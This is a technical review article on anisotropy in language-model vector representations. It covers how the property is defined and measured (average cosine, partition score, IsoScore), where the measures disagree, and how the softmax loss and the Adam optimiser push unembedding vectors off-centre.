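# Does anisotropy harm language models, or is it a harmless property of how they work?

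## What anisotropy is and what the disagreement is about

Language models represent text as vectors, lists of numbers that can be pictured as points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In most language models that researchers have examined, these vectors fill the space unevenly. They crowd into one region, or they spread widely along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest. This unevenness is called anisotropy, and a set of vectors spread evenly in all directions is called isotropic. Researchers in natural language processing have argued since the late 2010s about whether anisotropy is a fault. Some have blamed it for weak performance and designed corrections. Others have found that models work well with it, that it follows from ordinary training, or that models do somewhat better with more of it.

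### From tokens to vectors

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's vector in the embedding matrix, a table with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. At this point "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about money. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer recalculates every token's vector using the tokens around it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The small versions of BERT and GPT-2, two early models used in much of this literature, have twelve layers, and each hidden state is a list of 768 numbers. Both models are transformers, the now standard design that combines information across tokens through self-attention, a weighted average over other tokens.

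To predict the next token, a model like GPT-2 compares its final hidden state with a second table, the unembedding matrix, which also has one vector per token. Each token's score is the dot product of its vector and the hidden state, computed by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Many models use the same table for embedding and unembedding, in which case the two matrices are called "tied".

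People who want to know what a model has learned often compare its vectors, usually by cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v, this is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Reading a high cosine as "similar in meaning" assumes that unrelated words score around 0. Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, give an example in which this assumption fails. If randomly chosen words have an average cosine of 0.95, two words with a cosine of 0.9 are less similar than the average random pair, even though 0.9 looks high.

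### Two things under one name

Each vector can be plotted as a dot on graph paper. A round cloud of dots centred on the origin is isotropic, because the dots lie equally in every direction. The cloud is anisotropic if it is stretched or if its centre is away from the origin.

One is to slide the whole cloud to the right without changing its shape. Every dot then lies in roughly the same direction from the origin. If the cloud has a standard deviation of one unit each way and slides ten units, two randomly chosen dots have an average cosine of about 0.99. This is called a mean offset, because the average of all the vectors is far from zero.

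The other way is to keep the cloud centred on the origin but stretch it along one direction, which gives it unequal variance. Two dots on the same side of the origin then have a cosine near 1, and two on opposite sides have a cosine near −1. Both cases are equally common, so the average cosine is 0.

Subtracting the mean vector from every dot (centring) repairs the first cloud completely and does nothing for the second, which needs rescaling.

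Researchers disagree about which of the two should be called anisotropic. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) uses the strict statistical definition, under which vectors are isotropic when their covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity, meaning equal variance in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. This definition does not depend on the mean, so the shifted round cloud is isotropic and the cigar is not. Much of the earlier literature uses average cosine instead, which classifies the shifted cloud as anisotropic and the cigar as isotropic.

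The difference matters to anyone who uses cosine to measure similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, consider a coordinate that is large but nearly constant across tokens. It pushes every cosine towards 1, but the remaining differences between pairs still come from the rest of the vector, so the ranking of pairs is still informative. If a coordinate instead averages zero but varies enormously, the average cosine looks healthy even though that one coordinate determines which pairs count as similar.

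Real models mix the two. In the final layer of XLNet, another early transformer, Timkey and van Schijndel found one coordinate with a mean of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. That coordinate also had exceptionally high variance, so subtracting the mean did not stop it from dominating the comparison. They call such coordinates rogue dimensions.

Models with the same average cosine between random hidden states can differ greatly in how many directions it takes to capture most of the variance. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured 21 models, including OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, which both have an average cosine of 0.99. At the layer where each model's languages overlap most, capturing 98% of the variance takes 3,477 directions in OPT-6.7B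 and 2 in Qwen3-8B, so calling both models "highly anisotropic" hides a large difference between them.

### How the worry began

The worry started with static word vectors, which came before BERT and give each word the same vector in every context. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) examined several public sets, including word2vec and GloVe, and found both kinds of anisotropy. The mean vector was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical word vector. After they subtracted it, much of what remained lay in a subspace of around 8 dimensions out of 300. Removing the mean and the top few directions made the similarities between vectors match human ratings more closely, which suggested that isotropy was desirable.

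Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, then reported a more extreme case in a transformer they had trained to translate English into German, with tied matrices. When they projected its word vectors onto a plane, the vectors sat in a narrow cone to one side of the origin, and almost every pair had a positive cosine. In the same kind of plot, word2vec vectors and the output vectors of a small network that classifies handwritten digits were scattered around the origin.

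Gao and colleagues called this representation degeneration and attributed it to the way the prediction loss treats rare words. They argued that a tied model, which uses the same table to distinguish meanings at the input and candidate words at the output, does both badly when the vectors are bunched together. Adding a penalty on cosine similarity improved both language modelling and translation in their experiments.

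The same year, *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) made anisotropy a lasting research topic and shifted attention from the embedding table to the hidden states. It compared BERT and GPT-2 with ELMo, an older recurrent network with two hidden layers, using sentences from the 2012 to 2016 semantic textual similarity competitions, in which the same word appears in many contexts. For each layer, Ethayarajh averaged the cosine similarity between 1,000 randomly sampled word occurrences. This average would be 0 if the vectors favoured no direction.

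The average cosine similarity between random words was above 0 in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 except ELMo's input layer, which builds vectors from characters and ignores context. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. Higher layers generally had higher averages, but BERT's second-to-last layer had a higher average than its last.

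Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying a "narrow cone", a phrase still in use. The measurement shows only that the vectors point in a shared direction, which means the cloud they form is shifted away from the origin. It doesn't show whether that cloud is round or elongated.

The study mainly measured how much a word's vector changes with context, and used the random-pair average as a baseline to subtract. After this subtraction, words in the same GPT-2 sentence were hardly more similar than words from unrelated sentences. Ethayarajh concluded that high anisotropy is inherent to putting context into vectors, or at least a by-product of it. He suggested that a training penalty against anisotropy might improve results, but acknowledged that these models had already brought large gains while being highly anisotropic, and most of the later argument is about these two points.

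The basic observation has held up, though the numbers vary. Timkey and van Schijndel measured the average cosine similarity of 500,000 token pairs from Wikipedia and found 0.89 for GPT-2's last layer, 0.98 for XLNet's most extreme layer and only 0.51 for BERT's, compared with 0.13 for word2vec and 0.10 for GloVe.

Anisotropy also occurs in models that aren't transformers, such as ELMo. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M, a model that uses a running state instead of attention. That is much more extreme than the 0.99 the paper cites for BERT vectors averaged over a sentence, because a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees and 0.9999 to less than 1 degree.

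Anisotropy varies widely among recent large models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the embedding matrices of six and found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next highest by the paper's own measure.

### The positions

Gao and colleagues hold the oldest view, that anisotropy wastes capacity and makes models worse. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) goes further and attributes degenerate output to anisotropic token vectors. Degenerate output is the dull, repetitive text that language models of the time often produced. The paper's remedy reduced the problem substantially in both automatic and human evaluations, but it combines a training objective that spreads the vectors out with a new method of choosing each word, so the improvement does not by itself show that isotropy helped.

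Timkey and van Schijndel argue that the problem lies in how similarity is measured. They set individual coordinates of a model to zero and measured how much its predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT, and zeroing a dominant coordinate often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one. These coordinates therefore do affect the model's behaviour, but far less than they affect cosine similarity.

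Holmström and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about newer models. Anisotropy made some of the scores they tested for how much a model shares representations across languages misleading. But the two model families that best transferred skills learned in English to other languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the most anisotropic. This is only a correlation across five model families, but it is hard to reconcile with anisotropy being a serious handicap.

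Other papers examine what causes anisotropy. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found it in models that work on characters or bytes, and in many that process speech or images. Rare words cannot fully explain anisotropy in these models, and they suggest the attention mechanism as a cause. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, instead consider word frequency and the directions that training amplifies.

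The newest position is that anisotropy helps. Rudman and Eickhoff built a penalty that can raise or lower isotropy during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Lowering isotropy improved results in most cases across three models and nine tasks. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) give a possible reason in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*. A classifier works best when examples with the same label sit close together, and tight clusters are incompatible with even spread. The three researchers found more evidence in the literature for enforcing isotropy than against it, but judged that the vast majority of the favourable evidence relied on improper measures. They also noted that the favourable results come mostly from tasks that need graded rankings, such as rating how similar two words are.

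These positions conflict less than they seem to, partly because "inherent" and "harmless" are separate claims. A property that comes with the architecture can still be harmful, and one that results from a particular training recipe can be harmless. Godey and colleagues argue that anisotropy is inherent but reject the claim that it is harmless. They call it a problem throughout, and hope for training objectives that avoid it and produce better models.

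Whether anisotropy harms a model's predictions is also a separate question from whether it misleads people who compare the model's vectors. For example, in a model with untied embedding and unembedding matrices, adding the same vector c to every row of the unembedding matrix changes every token's score by the same amount, h·c, where h is the hidden state. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the predicted probabilities don't change. But if c is long enough, the average cosine between rows approaches 1, and anyone who used those cosines to compare meanings would conclude that all the tokens are near-synonyms.

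The example covers one matrix and a pure mean offset, so it does not settle the question for hidden states or unequal variance. The distinction is also less clear in practice, because a search engine that ranks documents by cosine similarity makes the same comparison as a person comparing vectors, and distorted scores make its results worse.

Even in the sharpest disagreement, between Gao and colleagues on one side and Rudman and Eickhoff on the other, both sets of results could be right, because the two groups changed different properties. Gao and colleagues lowered the cosines between word vectors in an embedding matrix. During fine-tuning, Rudman and Eickhoff changed how evenly hidden states spread. They also reported that a cosine penalty applied to hidden states moves their mean but does not change the isotropy of their variance.

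## How anisotropy is measured and why the measures disagree

Whether a model has become "more isotropic" depends on which measure a researcher reports. Most of the literature reports average cosine similarity, the partition score or IsoScore. Algebra shows that these measures respond to different properties of the vectors.

### Average cosine similarity

Most studies average the cosine over random pairs of vectors, as Ethayarajh did. Some papers report 1 minus the average, so 1 means isotropy instead of 0.

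For a whole set of n vectors there is a shortcut, which Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, used to process very large amounts of text. Divide each vector by its own length to get a unit vector û. The cosine of two vectors is then the dot product of their unit vectors, and the dot products of all ordered pairs add up to the squared length of the sum of the unit vectors. Subtracting the n cases in which a vector meets itself leaves

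average cosine = (‖û₁ + û₂ + … + ûₙ‖² − n) / (n² − n).

Machina and Mercer wanted the formula for its speed, since it takes one pass through the vectors instead of a comparison of every pair. It also helps interpret the average cosine similarity. If m is the mean of the n unit vectors, the right-hand side equals (n‖m‖² − 1)/(n − 1), which is close to ‖m‖² when n is large. For a given n, the average therefore depends only on the length of m.

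The average cosine mainly detects whether the mean is offset from the origin. Any cloud that is symmetric about the origin has m = 0, so a ball, a flat disc and a thin line through the origin all get an average of 0. If a round cloud with variance 1 in each of d directions is shifted by a vector of length a, two random vectors from it have a dot product of about a² and a squared length of about a² + d each, so their cosine is about a²/(a² + d) when d is large.

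Average cosine is an imperfect test even for a nonzero mean, because it depends on the mean of the unit vectors, which can differ from the mean of the vectors themselves. If a quarter of the points lie at +3 on a line and the rest at −1, their mean is 0, so centring changes nothing. But the mean of their unit vectors is −0.5, so the average cosine is 0.25. Centring brings the average cosine close to 0 only if long and short vectors are distributed fairly evenly around the new origin.

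### The partition score

The partition score grew out of a theory of static word vectors that Sanjeev Arora and colleagues published in 2016. In their model, a context is a vector c, and the probability of a word with vector x is exp(c·x) divided by Z(c), the sum of exp(c·x) over the vocabulary. Z is called the partition function. If the word vectors favour no direction, Z(c) is nearly the same for every c of length 1. Mu and Viswanath turned this property into a score:

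partition score = (smallest Z(c)) / (largest Z(c)), over all c of length 1.

They also expanded the exponential to see what the score depends on. To first order, the score is (1 − ‖μ‖)/(1 + ‖μ‖), where μ is the mean vector, so it depends only on the offset. The second-order term adds the smallest and largest singular values of the matrix of vectors, which describe how unequal the spread is. To second order, a score of 1 requires a zero mean and equal spread in every direction. The partition score thus mixes both kinds of anisotropy, and a low value could come from either or both.

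No formula gives the directions with the smallest and largest Z, so Mu and Viswanath tried only the eigenvectors of XᵀX, where X is the matrix with one vector per row. Later work used the same shortcut, including *SemPA* (2026), which applies the score to sentence vectors. The shortcut can overestimate the score when the cloud of vectors is shifted. Z is then largest in the direction of the shift and smallest in the opposite direction, but software returns only one of these two directions as an eigenvector, so the estimate misses the other. For a tight cloud shifted by 0.83, the true score is e^(−1.66), or 0.19, while the eigenvector estimate is e^(−0.83), or 0.44.

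The score also depends on the length of the vectors. Multiplying every vector by the same constant changes the exponentials but leaves all cosines and ratios between variances the same. As the vectors shrink towards zero, every exponential approaches 1 and so does the score, whatever the shape of the cloud.

Mu and Viswanath reported isotropy scores of 0.7 for word2vec and 0.065 for GloVe, which rose to 0.95 and 0.6 after they removed the mean and the top few directions. Vector length probably explains much of the initial tenfold gap, because the GloVe vectors were four times as long. Relative to the average word vector, the mean vector was about the same length in both models, at 34% in word2vec and 38% in GloVe.

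Vector length may also explain a more recent result. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) trained 108 small models under varied settings and measured their unembedding matrices. Most partition scores were close to 0.5, and they rose steadily with weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training. Shorter vectors would raise the score even if their arrangement stayed the same. The paper describes the score as insensitive to magnitude, but the exponentials in the partition function make it sensitive. It, too, offers an explanation compatible with a length effect, which is that weak weight decay lets vectors grow along a few directions and the partition function amplifies this growth.

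### IsoScore

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, argued that a measure of isotropy should follow the statistical definition, under which only the covariance matrix matters. Their score takes five steps:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the vectors and its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, which are the variances along the cloud's principal directions.
2. Rescale the list of eigenvalues so that its length is √d, the length of a list of d ones.
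3. Measure the distance between the rescaled list and the list of ones, and divide it by √(2(d − √d)), the largest distance possible. The result, δ, is 0 if all variances are equal and 1 if one direction has all the variance.
4. Convert δ into a number of dimensions in use, k = (d − δ²(d − √d))² / d.
5. Rescale k to run from 0 to 1: IsoScore = (k − 1)/(d − 1).

Most of this cancels out. Define

P = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

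The rescaled list and the list of ones both have squared length d, and their dot product is √(dP). The squared distance between them is therefore 2d − 2√(dP), which makes δ² equal to (d − √(dP))/(d − √d). With this value, the bracket in step 4 reduces to √(dP), so k is simply P, and

IsoScore = (P − 1)/(d − 1).

P is usually called the participation ratio. If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, P equals k. Rudman and colleagues proved the formula for that special case, but the derivation holds for any set of variances. Published figures also agree with the formula. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) lists IsoScore and the participation ratio for 19 encoders, which are models that turn a text into a single vector. The participation ratio divided by d never differs from IsoScore by more than 0.002.

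An artificial cloud built by Rudman and Eickhoff provides another check. It has 768 dimensions, with variances of 10, 6, 4 and 4 in four directions and 1 in the other 764. The variances add up to 788 and their squares to 932, so P = 788²/932, about 666, and the score is 665/767, about 0.87. Rudman and Eickhoff report 0.86.

Inverting the formula converts a score into the number of dimensions a model effectively uses. *Isotropy and Geometry of Pretrained Protein LMs* (2025) does this for models trained on protein sequences. Most use between 2 and 5 dimensions, but ProteinBERT, which scores 0.23, uses about 120.

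Such counts need care because squaring the variances gives a single large variance a lot of weight. Suppose one direction in 768 has a tenth of the total variance and the other 767 share the rest equally. P is then about 90 and IsoScore is 0.12. A cloud that fills 90 directions equally and has no spread in the other 678 gets the same score. Removing the largest direction would make the first cloud perfectly isotropic, but removing one direction would barely change the second.

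Papers also use the name "IsoScore" for different formulas. Kulkarni and colleagues compute theirs from the entropy of the eigenvalues (how evenly the total is shared out) instead of from P. On Rudman and Eickhoff's artificial cloud, the entropy formula gives 0.995 instead of 0.87, so values from the two formulas are not comparable.

### Two opposite clouds

The measures disagree most on clouds with only one kind of anisotropy. The table compares two clouds of normally distributed vectors in 768 dimensions, before and after dividing every vector by 100. The partition scores are exact values over all directions, not estimates from eigenvectors.

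| Cloud | Average cosine | Partition score | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round, variance 1 in every direction, shifted by a vector of length 83 | 0.90 | about 0 | 1 |
| Centred, variance 7,670 in one direction and 1 in the rest | 0 | about 0 | 0.0003 |
| The shifted cloud, divided by 100 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 1 |
| The stretched cloud, divided by 100 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.0003 |

The shifted cloud has an average cosine of 83²/(83² + 768), or 0.90, and an IsoScore of 1 because subtracting the mean leaves a perfect ball. The stretched cloud has an average cosine of 0 because it is symmetric about the origin. Its P is 8,437²/58,829,667, or 1.21, so it spreads along little more than one dimension.

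Average cosine and IsoScore therefore rank the two clouds in opposite order. The partition score is near 0 for both, but changing the units raises it to 0.68 for the stretched cloud, almost the value that Mu and Viswanath reported for unprocessed word2vec.

The numbers in the shifted case are realistic. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* reports average cosines between 0.86 and 0.99 for its 21 models. Rudman and colleagues found that the coordinates of GPT-2's mean vector on Wikipedia text run from −32 to 198, so a single coordinate can exceed the offset of 83. Unlike the example, real models usually have unequal variance as well as a shifted mean.

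### The case for IsoScore, and its results on language models

Rudman and colleagues tested these measures, along with two others, on artificial clouds. They asked whether each score

- ignores the mean,
- ignores an overall change in variance,
- falls as one variance grows,
- stays the same when the cloud rotates,
- rises in proportion to the number of dimensions in use, and
- remains stable when the data contain a small group with an extreme shape.

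IsoScore passed all six tests, the partition score passed two and average cosine passed one.

The tally makes the older measures look somewhat worse than they are. The test of overall variance raised the variance from 1 to 25 but kept the mean at 3 in each of five coordinates. The mean therefore shrank relative to the standard deviation, and average cosine failed for the same reason as in the first test. If the mean grows in proportion to the standard deviation, average cosine doesn't change.

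The partition score's failure on rotation looks like a calculation error. The test cloud was centred, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2 along its two axes, so the eigenvector estimate should be e^(−0.8), or 0.45, at any rotation. Rudman and colleagues report 0.445 before rotation and about 0.67 after it. Reading the eigenvector matrix by rows instead of columns would give e^(−0.4), or 0.67.

They also go too far in writing that the partition score will be close to 1 for any centred data. The stretched cloud is one counterexample, and a real model, Falcon-7B, is another. Machina and Mercer found that centring the unembedding matrices of the larger models in Pythia, an open research family, raised their scores to almost 1, but centring made no significant difference for Falcon-7B. A weaker criticism still holds, which is that a score near 1 after centring does not establish equal variance, because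 short vectors produce the same result.

The main argument still holds after these corrections, because average cosine does not detect unequal variance. Rudman and colleagues then measured every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on Wikipedia text. IsoScore was always below 0.18, which means a participation ratio below about 139 out of 768. Earlier work based on average cosine had concluded that later layers were more anisotropic, but IsoScore did not decline significantly with depth. A mean offset that grows from layer to layer, with little change in how unequal the variance is, would produce both results.

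Their average cosines were also much lower than those in earlier studies. Differences in the text or in how each group extracted its vectors are more likely causes than sampling noise. They attributed the gap to noise because they had sampled 250,000 pairs where others had used as few as 1,000. But a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the average of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03, which is too small to explain a large gap.

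### Small samples

IsoScore has a sampling problem of its own, and a more serious one. If a sample has fewer vectors than dimensions, its covariance matrix has no variance at all in some directions, even if the full cloud is perfectly round. Chance variation also makes the other eigenvalues more unequal than they should be. For normally distributed vectors, the participation ratio of a sample of n is approximately given by

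1/P(sample) = 1/P(true) + 1/n.

Rudman and Eickhoff's artificial cloud has a P of 666. A sample of 700 vectors from it would give a participation ratio of about 341 and an IsoScore of about 0.44, half the correct value. Rudman and Eickhoff showed this underestimate by drawing small samples from 250,000 such vectors, and advised using far more vectors than dimensions.

The formula also implies that the bias is negligible when a few directions dominate the cloud. For example, if the true participation ratio is 5, a sample of 700 gives 4.96. The error is large only for fairly isotropic clouds, so small samples are unlikely to explain the very low scores that researchers report for some language models.

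The bias is a real obstacle for anyone who wants to adjust isotropy during training, when a model processes only a small batch of text at a time. Rudman and Eickhoff needed a reliable score for each batch to build the penalty they used in fine-tuning, and designed a variant called IsoScore\* for the purpose. It relies on shrinkage, an established statistical technique that blends an unreliable covariance matrix with a more stable one:

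blended covariance = (1 − ζ) × batch covariance + ζ × reference covariance.

The reference comes from a much larger sample, and ζ is a number between 0 and 1. (One passage in the paper swaps the two weights, but its algorithm and appendices use this version.) The remaining steps are the same as in IsoScore, but use the eigenvalues of the blend. Setting ζ = 0 gives ordinary IsoScore, and at ζ = 1 the batch has no influence.

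In the test on the artificial cloud, the reference sample contained 75,000 vectors, and shrinkage made the estimate far more stable even for batches of 700. During training, Rudman and Eickhoff computed the reference from 250,000 token vectors and recomputed it after every pass through the data because the model's geometry kept changing. However, a higher ζ makes the score reflect the reference sample more and the batch less.

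### Whether the measures agree in practice

The measures can disagree more on artificial point clouds than on real models. If real models with a large offset also have very unequal variance, the measures would all rank them in roughly the same order.

*Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?* (Ait-Saada and Nadif, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether these measures agree. Ait-Saada and Nadif took document vectors from BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, using either the last layer or the average of all layers. They compared the raw vectors with three processed versions on five collections of documents, for 80 cases in total. For each case they calculated average cosine, the partition score and a variant of that score that uses the standard deviation of Z across the eigenvectors instead of its extremes. Correlations among these measures ranged from 0.73 to 1.0, and correlations between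 cosine and the partition measures on the same data ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Ait-Saada and Nadif concluded that the measures agree.

But they did not test IsoScore, and all the measures they tested respond to a mean offset. They also whitened one of the processed versions, which evened out the variance and produced by far the most isotropic vectors by their cosine measure. Including such an extreme treatment makes a high correlation more likely.

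The agreement is weaker across the 108 models of Kulkarni and colleagues, where average cosine and the partition score were largely uncorrelated. Average cosine varied widely, while the partition score stayed close to 0.5. In their comparison of models with untied matrices, average cosine fell from 0.91 in the smallest model to 0.66 in the largest, which suggests greater isotropy, but the partition score fell from 0.46 to 0.40, which suggests less.

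Parupudi's figures allow the comparison that Ait-Saada and Nadif left out. Across all 19 encoders, the rank correlation between IsoScore and average cosine is about −0.7. A high IsoScore and a low cosine both indicate isotropy, so this negative correlation means the two measures agree fairly well. But much of that agreement comes from the difference between plain language models and encoders fine-tuned to produce well-spread vectors. Parupudi classes nine of the encoders as anisotropic because a single coordinate has more than 1% of their variance. Among those nine, the correlation is about zero.

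Average cosine and IsoScore can rank the same two models in opposite order. The fine-tuned encoder E5-large has an average cosine of 0.70 and an IsoScore of 0.118, while the plain language model Qwen2.5-7B has 0.57 and 0.002. E5-large is therefore more anisotropic by average cosine, although Qwen2.5-7B is much more anisotropic by IsoScore. Nine models are too few to be sure, but the results suggest that the measures can separate well-spread encoders from anisotropic models and still disagree about which of those models are more anisotropic.

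Some researchers now report more than one measure. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) gives average cosine and IsoScore for each layer and treats them as separate properties. It describes cosine as a local measure and IsoScore as a global one. The cosine between two particular vectors is local, but the average over random pairs is as global as IsoScore, because it depends only on the mean of all the vectors after each is scaled to unit length.

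## How the prediction loss and the optimiser shift the vectors

In many language models, the vectors in the unembedding matrix lie mostly to one side of the origin. The best-developed explanation of this mean offset starts with how a single training step changes the vectors of all tokens except the correct one.

### One training step at the output layer

Suppose a model has produced the hidden state h, and the next token in the training text is y. If w_i is the unembedding vector of token i, softmax assigns that token the probability

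p_i = exp(w_i·h) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h).

The training loss is −log p_y, which is small when the right token had a high probability. Written out, it is

L = −w_y·h + log Σ_j exp(w_j·h).

Training needs the gradient of L with respect to each vector w_i. The second term contributes p_i h for every token, and the first contributes −h for the answer alone. Plain gradient descent takes a step against the gradient, so with a learning rate η

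- the answer's vector moves by +η(1 − p_y)h, and
- every other token's vector moves by −η p_i h.

The answer's vector moves towards the hidden state, which raises the answer's score in similar contexts. All the other vectors move directly away from the hidden state, each in proportion to the probability the model gave its token.

Every token is the wrong answer at most positions. Even "is" makes up only about 1% of the words in the translation data that Gao and colleagues used, so it is wrong at about 99% of positions. Training pushes a rare token's vector slightly away from the hidden state thousands of times for each time it pulls the vector closer. If the hidden states share a direction, as Ethayarajh found in GPT-2, these pushes all point roughly the opposite way, and the rare tokens' vectors move that way together.

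### When a token can escape every hidden state

Gao and colleagues turned this intuition into three theorems. The first covers an extreme case, a token that is in the vocabulary but never occurs in the training text. With the rest of the model fixed, the token's vector w affects the loss only through the sum

Σ_m log(exp(w·h_m) + C_m),

where h_m is the hidden state at position m and C_m is the sum of the exponentials for all the other tokens. This sum falls whenever the dot products w·h_m fall. A vector v is a "uniformly negative direction" if v·h_m is below 0 for every m. If such a direction exists, moving w along it lowers the loss at every position at once, and the loss keeps falling however far w goes. The optimal vector is therefore infinitely long, and all unused tokens head into the same cone of uniformly negative directions.

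By the second theorem, such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states (the smallest convex region that contains them all) does not include the origin.

Layer normalisation, the last operation before the unembedding matrix in many transformers, almost guarantees this. It shifts and rescales a vector's coordinates so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then multiplies coordinate k by a learned gain g_k and adds a learned bias b_k. The coordinates sum to 0 before the gain and bias, so every final hidden state x satisfies

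x_1/g_1 + … + x_d/g_d = b_1/g_1 + … + b_d/g_d.

The right-hand side is the same number for every token in every context. Ordinary training doesn't force this number to be 0, and if it isn't 0, either (1/g_1, …, 1/g_d) or its opposite is a uniformly negative direction.

The third theorem extends the argument to tokens that do occur, but rarely. It splits the loss into sentences without the token and the small share ε of sentences with it. Suppose the first part is strongly convex with constant α, meaning that it curves upwards at least that much everywhere. Suppose also that the second part never exceeds B in size and never curves downwards by more than β. Then the squared distance between the best vector for the whole loss and the best vector for the first part alone is at most

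4εB / (α − ε(α + β)),

as long as ε is below α/(α + β). This bound shrinks to 0 with ε. Two rare tokens are both absent from nearly all the same sentences, so their best vectors lie close together.

These theorems describe where the optimum lies when the rest of the model is held fixed. They don't describe the path training takes, a gap that Machina and Mercer point out. Machina and Mercer also show that a model can meet the condition by a very small margin. In the larger Pythia models, whose vectors are unusually isotropic, the bias is small relative to the gain, so the plane containing all the hidden states passes close to the origin.

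Layer normalisation is not necessary for anisotropy either. The argument depends on subtracting the mean, which RMSNorm, a variant common in recent models, does not do. Machina and Mercer mention a model from the LLM360 project that does not end in layer normalisation and is still much less isotropic than Pythia.

### The common enemy

In *Too Much in Common* (2021), Biś, Podkorytov and Liu described a "common enemy effect", in which each training step pushes the vectors of every token except the correct next one away from the hidden state. They also found that the vectors are close to isotropic around their own mean, so subtracting that mean removes most of the anisotropy. This changed the picture of the embedding matrix from a narrow cone to something more like a ball some distance from the origin. However, their evidence was the partition score, which cannot establish equal variance in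 every direction.

Machina and Mercer give two reasons why these pushes may not simply accumulate. A model that predicts confidently and correctly gives the other tokens very little probability, so the pushes are small. And if the hidden states point in many directions, pushes from different contexts partly cancel.

Machina and Mercer's measurements during training fit these objections. The partition score of the smallest Pythia model's unembedding matrix dropped sharply from its value at random initialisation, then rose until about a third of the way through training. It then fell steadily until the matrix was almost completely anisotropic. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the score declined gradually and settled at around 0.77. Machina and Mercer suggest that the effect reinforces itself once the vectors share a direction, but they could not say what starts it.

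*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out a more basic problem, which is that the updates to the unembedding vectors at any one position sum to zero. The correct token's vector moves by (1 − p_y)h, and the others together move by −(1 − p_y)h, because the probabilities sum to 1. The mean of the unembedding vectors therefore never moves under plain gradient descent, with or without momentum. The vectors of rare tokens can drift one way only if those of common tokens move the other way to balance them.

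With a fixed mean, the average cosine can still be positive, because many short vectors can point in roughly the same direction while a few long ones point the opposite way and offset them.

### What Adam changes

Language models are usually trained with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient (the first moment) and one of its square (the second moment). The step is the first moment divided by the square root of the second, so parameters with small or infrequent gradients get larger steps relative to their gradients. This helps a model learn about rare words.

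The first moments still add up to zero over the vocabulary, but Adam divides each token's first moment by a different number, so the resulting updates generally don't add up to zero.

For example, a model with a vocabulary of three tokens might give "mat" a probability of 0.60, "floor" 0.39 and "divan" 0.01, when the answer is "mat". Leaving out the learning rate, gradient descent moves the three vectors by +0.40h, −0.39h and −0.01h, which sum to zero. If "mat" and "floor" are equally common and the second moment of "divan" is 10,000 times smaller than theirs, Adam makes the step for "divan" 100 times larger relative to the other two. Ignoring the running averages, the moves are then +0.40h, −0.39h and −1.00h, which sum to −0.99h.

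This example relies on the second moment being much smaller for rare tokens, and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk show that it is. A token's average squared gradient has one part from positions where it is the answer and another from positions where it is not:

frequency × average of (1 − p_i)² + (1 − frequency) × average of p_i²,

all multiplied by the average squared hidden state. In their models, the first average had no relation to the token's frequency (R² = 0.003), while the second was nearly proportional to it (R² = 0.92). Both parts therefore grow with frequency. Direct measurements of the second moment at ten points in the training of three models also fitted a straight line through frequency fairly well, with an average R² of 0.85. Adam's step relative to the gradient is thus roughly proportional to one over the square root of a token's frequency.

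The algebra shows only that the mean can move under Adam. Adam enlarges a rare token's pulls as well as its pushes, so a steady drift needs an imbalance between them. There is such an imbalance at the start of training. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each a probability of about 1 in 50,000. For a token that occurs once in 10 million positions, this is 200 times too high, so the pushes on it far outweigh the pulls until the model has learned how rare it is.

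### Training with Coupled Adam

The proposed remedy, Coupled Adam, replaces each token's second moment with the average over the vocabulary. The updates to all token vectors then have the same scale, and they again add up to zero. The rest of the network still uses standard Adam.

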